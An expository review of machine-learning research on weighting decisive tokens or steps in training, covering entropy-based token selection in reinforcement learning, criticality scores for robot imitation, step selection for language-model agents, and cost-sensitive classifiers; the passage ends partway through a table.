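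The pivotal tokens they found were often not mistakes. To solve one equation, the model could multiply both sides by each denominator separately or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to reach the right answer by cross-multiplying. A token's effect on the outcome can therefore depend on the weaknesses of the model that continues from it.

The team then trained Phi-4 to prefer the better of two single tokens at each pivotal point. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 47.3% to 53.6%. A second round of training, on whole answers, raised it to 56.1%. Without the first round, the second gave 52.4%. Targeting pivotal tokens may not account for all of the first round's benefit, because the two rounds also used different questions and different ways of judging answers.

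Some questions have no single right answer, but a token can still change where the text ends up. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) therefore compares the full range of final answers that follow a token with the range that follows an alternative. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the token is a forking token. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, use a simpler test, for a model that judges whether two figures in a company's reports refer to the same fact:

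1. Select the five positions in an answer where the model's entropy is highest.
2. At each position, substitute each of the three most probable alternatives.
3. Sample ten continuations from each substitute.
4. Count the position as a fork if, for at least one substitute, more than half of the continuations reach a different verdict.

In one answer, the forks included a choice between "2024" and "2023" and a choice between "different" and "consistent". The second choice practically determines the verdict, so it had to be a fork. The method also can't find a consequential token outside the five most uncertain positions, because it selects positions by entropy and uses rollouts only to discard false alarms.

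### Beyond the 80/20 Rule

Entropy is attractive because it can be computed from a model's next-token probabilities, without rollouts. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it on more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.01 on 50.64% of the tokens. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means that one has a probability of about 99.9%. Only 20% of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

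Tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new piece of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The researchers called the top 20% of tokens by entropy "forking tokens", and did not use rollouts to identify them.

They tested this interpretation by changing the sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the choice of token more random, and one below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more likely. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at other tokens. Moderately raising it at forking tokens improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense.

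Part of this result is unavoidable, because a lower temperature barely affects a choice that is already 99.9% certain, and a higher one can introduce errors into thousands of words and formulas that should be certain. The improvement from extra randomness at forking tokens also suggests that several options are often acceptable, or that the model can recover from a poor one, so the result doesn't show that each forking token has high stakes. If only one option at a typical fork led to the right answer and the model already favoured it, extra randomness should hurt.

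The main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. The standard method, here a version called DAPO, gives every token the same credit, positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. Like log loss, it treats a comma the same as the choice of how to solve the problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues instead trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives percent accuracy for each version, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

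| Base model | Tokens used in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

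Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. With the two larger models, using the top 10% was slightly worse than using the top 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. The 32B model trained on selected tokens also did better on programming problems, although its training problems were mostly mathematical. Selection also helped Llama-3.1-8B, but the scores were so low that the researchers found this result less convincing.

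The half of all tokens with almost no entropy contribute very little to training, which helps explain why a fifth of the tokens can be enough. When a model samples a token with probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, as it is under log loss. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, 1 − p averages 0.48. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, it averages 0.002, which is 240 times smaller.

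That doesn't explain why leaving tokens out improved the larger models. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that it kept the models exploring different approaches, since average entropy stayed higher during training. The longer answers may also have helped. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 11-point gain on the 2025 set is about three more problems solved. Still, selection raised the average score at all three sizes, and the gains grew with size.

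### When indecision has no consequences

A model's next-token entropy can be high even when the choice is trivial. Pang and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its probability between "company" and "company's", although both words lead to the same verdict. This is why they added rollouts to their test.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, found many more cases where a token's entropy doesn't match its function. To find phrases that organise a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", they automatically grouped phrases of three to five words by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They call the tokens in these phrases planning tokens. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but less than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected variation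 in wording or calculation.

However, planning tokens are not always consequential, and other tokens can be. "Let's consider the case" may be a habitual phrase that changes nothing, while a wrong digit, which the method never counts as planning, can make the answer wrong. The researchers found that reinforcement learning often improved routine steps such as calculation first, and planning later. The 10% figure therefore shows that entropy is a poor guide to planning, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining tokens were consequential.

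They also tested whether planning tokens deserve more weight in reinforcement learning. Their method, HICRA, increases the credit for these tokens by 20% in correct answers and reduces the penalty by 20% in wrong ones. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 89.0% when trained with HICRA and 83.0% with ordinary training. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HICRA gained 1.8 points on the same test but lost 1.4 on another.

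Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *ARES* that words such as "but" and "however" sometimes have very low entropy even when they mark an important shift, while punctuation and minor words often have high entropy. They could identify important moments better by averaging entropy over four to eight consecutive tokens. This can be consistent with the high average entropy of "however" in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, because a word can be uncertain on average and still be almost inevitable after a paragraph that has run into a problem. The decision may have come earlier, in the tokens that created the problem.

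The same distinction may explain why so many critical tokens were numbers and operators. Tokens in formulas usually have low entropy, but the model may be unsure about the particular plus sign that ruins a solution.

Attempts to shorten models' reasoning have also given conflicting results. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews a test on 50 problems in which removing up to 80% of the low-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged, while removing high-entropy steps reduced it sharply. It also reviews work showing that discarding high-entropy tokens can improve accuracy, and concludes that there is no consensus on whether high entropy marks genuine forks in the reasoning or only uncertainty.

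### Entropy is not loss on human text

Even if the tokens a model is undecided about were always consequential, that wouldn't show that the model had learned them badly. The entropy in these experiments comes from the model's own probabilities as it writes its own text, whereas loss on human text depends on what a person wrote.

| Model's probability of A | How often people choose A | Entropy | Average loss on human text | Gap that training could close |
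|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0.06 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The first two cases have the same entropy and average loss, but only the second leaves the model more to learn. A search for high-entropy tokens would miss the third case, as MiLe Loss does. To show that a model imitates people worst at decisive tokens, researchers would have to estimate how often people choose each option there, which none of these experiments does.

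### What reinforcement learning changes

The best evidence that a few choices separate a weak solver from a strong one comes from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four such pairs on MATH500. They had each base model write solutions and recorded which token its trained counterpart ranked highest at every position. The two models disagreed on only about 1% to 4% of tokens. Where they disagreed, the trained model's choice was typically the base model's second or third most likely token. It was outside the base model's top five on at most 0.12% of tokens. The base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high where the models disagreed as where they agreed.

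The researchers then let the base model write, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. Random replacements from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than the base model alone.

The exact match is true almost by definition, because both models always took their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement recreates the trained model's answer word for word. The small number of corrections needed is more informative. In a stronger test, the researchers used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2. This matched the trained model exactly for one pair and came close for another. For the other two pairs, it was a large improvement on the base model, but some of the useful changes were apparently at positions where the base model was more certain.

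Akgül and colleagues also developed a training method called ReasonMaxxer. It samples 20 solutions to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. At high-entropy positions, it makes tokens from correct solutions more probable and tokens from wrong solutions less probable. Elsewhere, it keeps the model close to its original probabilities. ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It cost $4, while the reinforcement learning cost an estimated $200. Averaged over six tests, ReasonMaxxer did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning for some models and slightly worse for others.

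In one variation, the researchers trained only on the correct solutions, which amounts to minimising log loss at the selected tokens, and accuracy reached 39.8%. Selecting tokens and imitating good examples therefore provided about half of the gain. The rest required examples of what not to do, which training with log loss on demonstrations can't include.

### Competing explanations

These results partly support the claim that likelihood training leaves models poor at choosing decisive tokens. The base models had learned from human text with log loss and had most of the knowledge they needed, yet they often ranked a better token second. Changing a few of these choices greatly improved their results, though each change may have barely changed the average loss.

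A base model is trained to predict text, including solutions by people who make mistakes. If most writers use the wrong method on some problem, a model that imitates them perfectly usually does too. Its probabilities for the decisive token are then correct as predictions, and reinforcement learning improves the results by moving the model away from what those writers would do.

Another possibility is that the base model can produce better answers than it does when it chooses one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with "so" 60% of the time and "but" 40% of the time. After "so" it divides its probability equally among six endings, while after "but" it always writes the same one. Each complete answer that begins with "so" then has a probability of 0.1, and the one that begins with "but" has 0.4. A model that always takes the most probable next token writes "so", even though the most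 probable complete answer begins with "but".

Power sampling, which requires no training, favours complete answers to which the model assigns high probability. It raises the probability of each answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results. In this example, "but" was originally the second most likely first word, and with power sampling it would begin the answer about 98% of the time.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate version that concentrates on high-entropy parts of the text. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 75.8% of MATH500. Akgül and colleagues measured 37.4% for the same base model and 70.6% after reinforcement learning, although the test conditions may not be comparable. If changing the sampling method can improve results this much, the base model's probabilities must already contain much of the information about which choices are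 good.

Reinforcement learning is also bound to make most of its changes where a model is uncertain, because it can only reward tokens that the model samples, and it adjusts uncertain ones the most. If a model gives a wrong step a probability of 99.99%, it will almost never sample the right one, so training won't correct the mistake. ReasonMaxxer and the Phi-4 team's search also exclude problems that the model always fails. The small number of changes therefore shows where this training can help, and the training could leave many confident mistakes uncorrected.

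### Right and wrong answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, with some from programming, science questions and financial reports. These tasks suit rollouts because a program can check thousands of answers and a failed attempt does no harm. Most of the models tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may have different weak points.

These tests also score answers only as right or wrong, so a slip in arithmetic and a completely mistaken method both score zero. But when a model manages someone's files, deleting the only copy of a document is much worse than choosing a clumsy folder name. Rollouts could measure that difference if researchers scored each outcome by severity and ran the model in a safe copy of the system. Rare disasters would require far more samples, though. If a token leads to disaster in one continuation out of 1,000, there is a 94% chance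 that 64 rollouts will include no disasters.

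## Robots and software agents trained with more weight on critical steps

Simulated robots allow a more direct test of equal weighting than text does. Researchers can score how much each demonstrated step matters, retrain the imitator with more weight on the high-scoring steps, and count how often it completes the task. Ciftci and colleagues did this with a score called SCRIM (State Criticality Measure).

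### Measuring criticality with an adversary

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed an earlier measure of criticality to help people decide when to trust a robot. They suggested showing users how the robot acts in the situations where its choice matters most. A user who has seen and approved those actions can resist the urge to step in when such a situation arises. If a situation the user considers critical is not critical under the robot's policy, the user should take control immediately. The measure of criticality is the Q of the best action minus the average Q of all actions, so a situation is critical if a random action would be much worse than the best one.

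SCRIM, by contrast, considers only errors up to a small size ε. If a* is the demonstrator's action in situation s, and δ is an error no larger than ε, then

C(s) = Q(s, a*) − min Q(s, a* + δ)

where the minimum is over all permitted errors. C(s) is therefore the worst drop in the expected outcome that a small error can cause. Ciftci and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Train an imitator in the ordinary way and freeze it.
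2. Train a second network, the adversary, to add a small disturbance to each of the imitator's actions. Its reward is −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it learns which disturbances do the most damage.
3. At the same time, train a critic to predict the adversary's reward from the situation and the disturbed action.
4. At every step of the demonstrations, use the critic to compare the demonstrator's action with the same action plus the adversary's disturbance. The difference is the step's score.

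The critic's predictions assume that the adversary keeps interfering for the rest of the task, so the score only approximates C(s).

If ε is too small, no step looks critical, and if it is too large, every step does. For a cube-stacking task, Ciftci and colleagues set ε to 0.005 on a scale where actions range from −1 to 1. Random noise of that size at every step cut the imitator's success rate from 72% to 24%.

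They also give a theoretical reason to use criticality as a weight. If the demonstrator's action is the best one nearby and Q changes smoothly around it, the damage from a small error grows with the square of the error. An error half the size of ε then costs at most about a quarter of C(s). Applying this to the performance difference formula gives, for small errors,

shortfall ≲ Σₛ n(s) × C(s) × (error in s / ε)²

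where n(s) counts the demonstrator's visits to s and discounts later ones. The right-hand side is a squared-error loss in which each situation has a weight of C(s). The assumption of smoothness is doubtful in many robot tasks, since a gripper either holds the hammer or drops it.

In practice, Ciftci and colleagues use a different rule to set the weights. They standardise each score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives z. They then make each weight proportional to e^(z/T) and scale the weights to average 1. T controls how concentrated the weights are. For cube stacking T was 1.97, so a step one standard deviation above the mean got about 1.7 times the weight of a step at the mean, and a step three standard deviations above it got 4.6 times. If the demonstrator acts consistently, these weights leave the imitator's target unchanged.

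### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The four simulated tasks were stacking one cube on another (StackCube), turning taps of ten designs (TurnFaucet), inserting a peg into a hole (PegInsertion), and picking up a hammer and driving in a nail (Hammer). The first three had about 1,000 demonstrations each. Hammer had only 20, and its imitation policy took camera images as input.

Ciftci and colleagues compared SCRIM against equal weights and against four other scores. They adjusted T so that every set of unequal weights was about equally concentrated. The table gives percent success over 100 attempts.

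| Steps given more weight | StackCube | TurnFaucet | PegInsertion | Hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| High SCRIM score | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |
| High variance of Q across actions | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Large gap between best and average Q | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| Small movements | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Gripper close to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

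With 100 attempts per method, the difference between SCRIM and equal weights has a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points on each task. The gains of 23 points on StackCube and 22 on Hammer are about four standard errors, too large to be sampling noise. The 8-point gain on TurnFaucet is only about one standard error, and the 1-point loss on PegInsertion is negligible. The average gain of 13 points is also about four standard errors.

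This calculation covers only chance differences between attempts. Retraining an imitator from a new random start can also change its success rate, and the paper gives only one rate for each method. SCRIM's figures on StackCube and TurnFaucet are also the best among several settings of T and ε. On StackCube, the other settings gave 73% to 87%, all above the 68% for equal weights, so the benefit is probably real but may be smaller than 23 points. On TurnFaucet, the other settings gave 37% to 46%, compared with 39% for equal weights.

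The researchers then tested SCRIM weights on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the gains are five and eight extra successes. The tape gain is 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be chance, but the stacking gain is only 1.5 standard errors and could be chance.

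SCRIM can also be used to select training data. In simulation, imitators trained with equal weights on the full demonstrations succeeded 48.5% of the time on average. The average was 47.0% with a random quarter of the steps and 54.0% with a quarter sampled to favour high SCRIM scores.

To test whether high scores mark vulnerable steps, Ciftci and colleagues let the adversary disturb the imitator at only a fraction of steps. On StackCube, disturbing the highest-scoring 5% of steps reduced success by 13 points, compared with 6 points for a random 5%. On Hammer, disturbing the highest-scoring 10% reduced success by 20 points, compared with 1 point for a random 10%. Random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps reduced success by at most 3 points on each of the four tasks. Critical steps are therefore vulnerable to errors in particular directions, so an imitator's ordinary errors may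 do less damage there than the scores suggest.

### Errors at critical steps

For StackCube, where performance improved, Ciftci and colleagues also ranked the demonstrated steps by criticality and by the size of the imitator's error. With the equal weights of ordinary training, the errors tended to be larger at more critical steps. SCRIM weights flattened this relationship by reducing the errors at those steps.

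That reduction suggests that the errors did not come only from an unpredictable demonstrator, because extra weight would then have corrected little. However, the critic learns from attempts by the same imitator whose errors are being ranked. Steps that the imitator handles badly could therefore look more critical, which would create some correlation between the error and criticality rankings.

On PegInsertion, the imitator's errors were no larger at critical steps than at other steps, and Ciftci and colleagues think this is why SCRIM weights did not help. In their view, weighting improves an imitator only if the imitator is less accurate at critical steps than elsewhere. Weights can't add strategies or recoveries that are missing from the demonstrations.

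This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the peg imitator still failed about three times out of four. It may have been no worse at critical steps than at others, but still not accurate enough for such a precise task. A shortage of data could be part of the reason, since training on a random quarter of the steps cut success on PegInsertion from 26% to 14%, while success on the other three tasks hardly changed or rose slightly. More demonstrations of the insertion might have helped even though weighting did not.

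### When the weights are wrong

Giving more weight to steps where the gripper is close to the object cut average success from 48.5% to 2%, even though grasping and placing happen at those steps. Ciftci and colleagues attribute this to too little weight on the steps that are actually critical. Another likely reason is that the robot has to reach the object before it can grasp it, and it may never do so if it hardly trains on the approach.

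Wen and colleagues saw a similar failure in simulated driving. When they put too much weight on a small set of important moments, the imitator sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. Small mistakes on ordinary steps do little harm only if the imitator can correct them. If training gives those steps too little weight, the imitator may fail long before it reaches a critical one.

### Weights from recordings alone

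Wen and colleagues' method for driving needs only the recordings, whereas SCRIM requires a robot that can practise. They designed it for imitators they call copycats, such as the car that never leaves the red light.

A small network first learns to predict each action from the previous actions, without images. Its errors are largest when the driver responds to something new, such as a light turning green. The main imitator then trains with more weight on those moments, called keyframes.

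Their analysis explains why equal weighting favours a copycat. Suppose the copycat has a squared error of 1 at keyframes, which make up 0.5% of steps, and no error elsewhere. Its average error is then 0.005. If the best driver the network can realistically learn has an average error of 0.01, spread evenly over all steps, training will favour the copycat. Weighting keyframes ten times as heavily as other steps raises the copycat's weighted average error to about 0.048 and leaves the driver's at 0.01, so training now favours the driver.

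In a driving simulator with dense traffic, keyframe weights raised the share of successful trips from 33.0% to 43.4% for an imitator that saw earlier images as well as the current one. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 0.8 points, well below the difference. An imitator that saw only the current image and the car's speed succeeded on 42.7% of trips, so the weights mostly removed the harm from seeing earlier images. When Wen and colleagues hid the car's speed, which made the earlier images necessary, success was 9.2% with the current image alone, 25.7% with earlier images, and 36.8% with earlier images and keyframe weights.

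Ordinary training also left this imitator's largest errors at the keyframes. When speed was available, the weights reduced those errors considerably and raised the errors at other steps slightly. Because there are far more of these other steps, the average error on held-out recordings rose a little even though the car drove better. The model trained with MiLe Loss also had a worse average than the model it outperformed.

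Other ways of choosing weights made the imitator worse. Success fell to 20.3% with more weight on rare actions, and to 3.0% with boosting, which repeatedly increases the weight of steps the imitator gets wrong. Keyframes don't measure stakes either. They probably work in driving because a sudden change of action is usually a response to something on the road. Wen and colleagues warn that the method could give large weights to recording errors, which are also hard to predict from earlier actions.

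### Rare behaviours

Parekh and colleagues used a simulated robot arm to test the effect of a behaviour being rare in the training data. In their simplest theoretical model, the imitator has a single parameter, and each behaviour requires a different value of it. Ordinary training sets the parameter to the average of those values, weighted by each behaviour's share of the data. If two thirds of the data require a value of 1 and one third require −1, the result is one third, which is wrong for both behaviours. A neural network can fit different behaviours separately, and the theory then gives only an upper limit on a rare behaviour's loss, equal to the average loss divided by that behaviour's share of the data.

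The experiments show that the problem can persist in neural networks. In one task, a robot had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position, while the unbalanced ones had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others, keeping the total at 63. In a second task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and move a slider if it was off. The datasets for this task had either 15 demonstrations of each behaviour or 10 of one and 20 of the other. Parekh and colleagues trained ten imitators on each dataset. Success at the rarer behaviour was significantly lower than with balanced data in all five comparisons.

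Fewer demonstrations of a behaviour mean both less weight and less information. To separate these effects, Parekh and colleagues also repeated the rare demonstrations until each behaviour had an equal share of the training data. Repetition adds no information, yet success was about the same as with balanced data in four of the five cases, so the lower weight explains much of the harm. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often gets in the way and the imitator probably needed more varied examples.

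Automatic weighting can go wrong when some demonstrations are poor. Re-Mix, a method from 2024, gives more weight to behaviours whose loss stays high compared with a reference model's. When a third of the block-picking demonstrations were poor, Re-Mix raised their share of the weight from 33% to 53%, and the robot did worse than with equal weights. Parekh and colleagues' method first estimates the lowest loss achievable on each group of demonstrations, then tries to bring every group equally close to its own minimum. It gave the poor demonstrations 6% of the weight, and the robot succeeded more often.

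### Agents that learn from selected steps

Language-model agents carry out tasks by alternating between writing and actions such as searching the web. A step here is one turn, which can contain many tokens. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to read expert demonstrations and select at most 30% of the steps as critical, looking for those where the agent makes a plan, notices important information, takes a decisive action or corrects a mistake. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on those steps alone, keeping the rest of each demonstration as context.

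The table compares this with other ways of choosing steps. The scores are averages over ten environments that appeared in training and four that did not, including games, household tasks and the use of software tools.

| Steps used for training | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.52 | 36.18 |
| 30% selected by GPT-4o | 65.91 | 38.36 |
| 30% selected at random | 59.90 | 38.04 |
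| 30% from those GPT-4o rejected | 56.17 | 29.88 |
| 30% with the highest loss | 53.21 | 22.13 |

Training on the steps GPT-4o selected beat training on random steps by 6 points in familiar environments but by only 0.3 in new ones. In new environments, then, nearly all of its advantage over training on every step could have come from using fewer steps. Training on the steps with the highest loss gave the worst results. Chen and colleagues suggest that this taught the model to copy the expert's style, because loss reflects the expert's peculiarities as well as a step's importance.

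Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify important steps from their text, without testing what would have happened otherwise. For two environments, they also selected steps with rollouts, as researchers have done for tokens in mathematics. They ran the agent five times from each step and kept the steps where its average result changed sharply. Agents trained on the two selections performed almost identically. In one environment they scored 78.93 with GPT-4o's selection and 78.58 with the rollout selection, and in the other both scored 60. This is only weak support for using GPT-4o to select steps, because five rollouts give a rough estimate and different selections could produce equal scores.

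*AREX* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, measured whether such an agent, in this case one that answers difficult questions by searching the web, learns key steps less well than ordinary ones. Its developers used rules to identify three kinds of key step in successful demonstrations: finding the first useful evidence after a long search, abandoning a wrong lead, and updating the agent's notes with verified evidence and open questions. After training on complete demonstrations, the agent's average loss per token was 0.232 on ordinary steps and 19% to 29% higher on the three kinds of key step, at 0.277, 0.298 and 0.300 respectively.

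A higher loss doesn't prove that the agent had more to learn, because the moment at which an expert gives up on a lead may just be hard to predict. A second experiment makes it less likely that this difficulty alone explains the higher loss. The full version of AREX, which received extra training on key steps, scored 82.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A version that received the same amount of extra training on random steps scored 74.1%. The comparison still doesn't separate the importance of the key steps from their difficulty, because the developers didn't train another version on ordinary steps with equally high loss.

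### Important steps that set a bad example

Giving an important step more weight in training helps only if the demonstrator handled that step well. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the agent GLM-5.3 on 350 records of AI agents training other models. They tested it by giving it ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model, then scored that model on six tests in subjects such as mathematics, health and programming.

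The agent's overall score was 36.56 before it learned from the records and 45.61 after it trained on all of their steps. Training only on steps selected by importance, as ATLAS does, lowered the score to 43.21, while selecting steps by the quality of the decision raised it to 48.24. The two methods kept similar shares of the tokens, 77% and 75%.

The researchers had GLM-5.3 judge the quality of each decision by whether it rested on a sound analysis, suited the goal and was carried out properly. They didn't rely on the final result, because a successful project can include bad decisions. Similarly, a driving recording might show someone braking too late for a pedestrian, who jumps clear. The trip ends well, but putting extra weight on that critical step would teach the imitator to brake late.

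Zheng and colleagues raised the share of selected steps far above 30% to match their own method, so the experiment does not test ATLAS at its best. But it shows that importance alone is not always a good basis for choosing what to imitate.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* by starting from the agent's own failures. At each step of a failed attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them along with the original. If the original scores poorly and an alternative scores well, the agent takes the alternative and continues on its own. If the agent then completes the task, they treat the step as critical and train the agent to prefer the alternative to the original action.

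This training used only 16% of the steps. It raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's accuracy to 49.5% on 103 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. That is a relative gain of 37% over the same agent trained only by imitation. A single success after changing a step doesn't prove that the step was decisive, since the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The method also goes beyond imitation, because the agent learns from its own failed actions and the researchers check every outcome.

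### The cost of finding out what matters

Measuring stakes requires some of the information that imitation learning was meant to work without. SCRIM needed between 100,000 and a million simulated interactions per task, plus a signal for success or failure. On the real robot, it needed 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging tape, while the adversary acted to make each one fail. Causing failures on purpose is acceptable with cubes and tape, but nobody could safely train such an adversary on a public road.

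Some of this work can be done in a simulator. Ciftci and colleagues reconstructed their cube-stacking demonstrations in simulation and computed the scores there. These scores correlated with those from the real robot and peaked at the same phases of the task. Using the simulated scores as training weights raised success in simulation from 40% to 66%, but the researchers haven't yet tested the resulting imitator on the real robot.

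Rollouts are safer for language-model agents but can still take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues consider 2,000 demonstrations of 25 steps each. One rollout from every step would take the agent about 650,000 steps, and the five rollouts per step that they used would take over three million. Having GPT-4o select the steps takes much less computation, but the results depend on the model used. When Llama-3.1-70B selected them instead, the trained agent's score in one environment fell from 78.93 to 67.23. AREX's rules avoid rollouts but require questions with known answers.

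A success signal could also be used for reinforcement learning instead of weighting. Ciftci and colleagues compared SCRIM with a method that learns small corrections to the imitator's actions from the same number of simulated interactions. With the corrections, the robot never succeeded on StackCube or PegInsertion and succeeded 16% of the time on TurnFaucet, compared with 85%, 18% and 52% with SCRIM weights. On Hammer, the corrections did slightly better, with 79% against 74%. The researchers attribute SCRIM's advantage to the fact that many actions can ruin a task and few can rescue it, which makes harmful actions easier for an adversary to find than helpful ones are for the correction method. When simulated interactions are limited, it may therefore be more efficient to learn where an imitator is vulnerable and reweight the demonstrations than to search for better actions directly.

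The weights also depend on what the success signal covers. If a robot stacks the cube but knocks over a glass on the way, SCRIM's signal counts the attempt as a success. Aiming for the glass then doesn't further the adversary's objective, so the steps where the robot passes close to it get no extra weight.

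## Classifiers trained with the costs of error in the loss

The experiments with robots and software agents all put information about stakes into training. Hospitals and banks can instead use a model to estimate how likely something is, and whoever makes the decision then takes the costs of error into account. If this works as well as weighting, nobody needs to change the training loss.

### Probabilities first, costs later

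Suppose a model estimates from a chest X-ray the probability p that a patient has pneumonia. Missing a case costs 19 times as much as treating a healthy patient, and correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the patient untreated then has an expected cost of 19p, and treatment has an expected cost of 1 − p. Treatment is cheaper when

19p > 1 − p, or p > 1/20

Among 1,000 patients who each have a 10% probability of pneumonia, about 100 have it. Treating nobody costs 1,900 units and treating everybody costs 900, so a doctor should treat them all, although most are healthy. At a probability of 2%, treating nobody costs 380 units and treating everybody costs 980.

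*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. The costs can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a card transaction gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 transaction if it exceeds 3.8%. The same model can be used for both, with a different cut-off for each. The documentation of scikit-learn, a programming library for machine learning, includes an example that adjusts the cut-off in this way.

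A developer could instead train the X-ray model with a weight of 19 on pneumonia. If the true probability is 5%, a perfect learner would then output 50%, so diagnosing pneumonia above 50% would lead to the same decisions as before. Elkan recommends neutral training, partly because changing the balance of the classes had little effect on the learning methods he examined. Neutral training is also more flexible, because a hospital that considers a missed case only nine times as bad as a false alarm can move the threshold to 1/10 without retraining the model.

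But the threshold can fail when the probabilities are wrong. If the model gives 3% to a group of patients of whom 8% have pneumonia, the rule wrongly leaves them untreated. Omnipredictors are a formal concept meant to deal with imperfect models. *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines them as predictors whose predictions can be adjusted to any loss in a chosen family and then do almost as well on that loss as the best rule in a comparison set. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, prove that for outcomes with two possible values, learning such a predictor takes hardly more data than minimising a single loss. Their proof relies on specially designed algorithms, so it doesn't cover every network trained on log loss. It also assumes that losses lie between −1 and 1. If the loss from a miss is 999 times the loss from a false alarm, rescaling shrinks the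 false alarm's loss to about 0.001, and the permitted error has to be smaller still to be useful.

### A weight of 99 on pneumonia

If a model learns imperfectly, including the costs of error in the training loss might help it focus on the distinctions that matter. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption the aligned learning premise and finds that it failed in both of the paper's applications.

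For the first, they took 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one of fourteen conditions or with no finding, and trained a 121-layer network on 70% of them. In the weighted version, one condition had 99 times the weight of every other class. In the neutral version, all classes had equal weight. After training the neutral version, they multiplied its probability for the chosen condition by 99 and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. They then judged both versions on held-out images by the weighted loss, which only the weighted version had been trained on.

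The second application used a vision transformer, a network with an architecture similar to a language model's, to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. The extra weight went to the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five training runs. The label score counts correct final labels, with more credit for the emphasised class.

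| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, neutral training then adjustment | Label score, weighted | Label score, neutral then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
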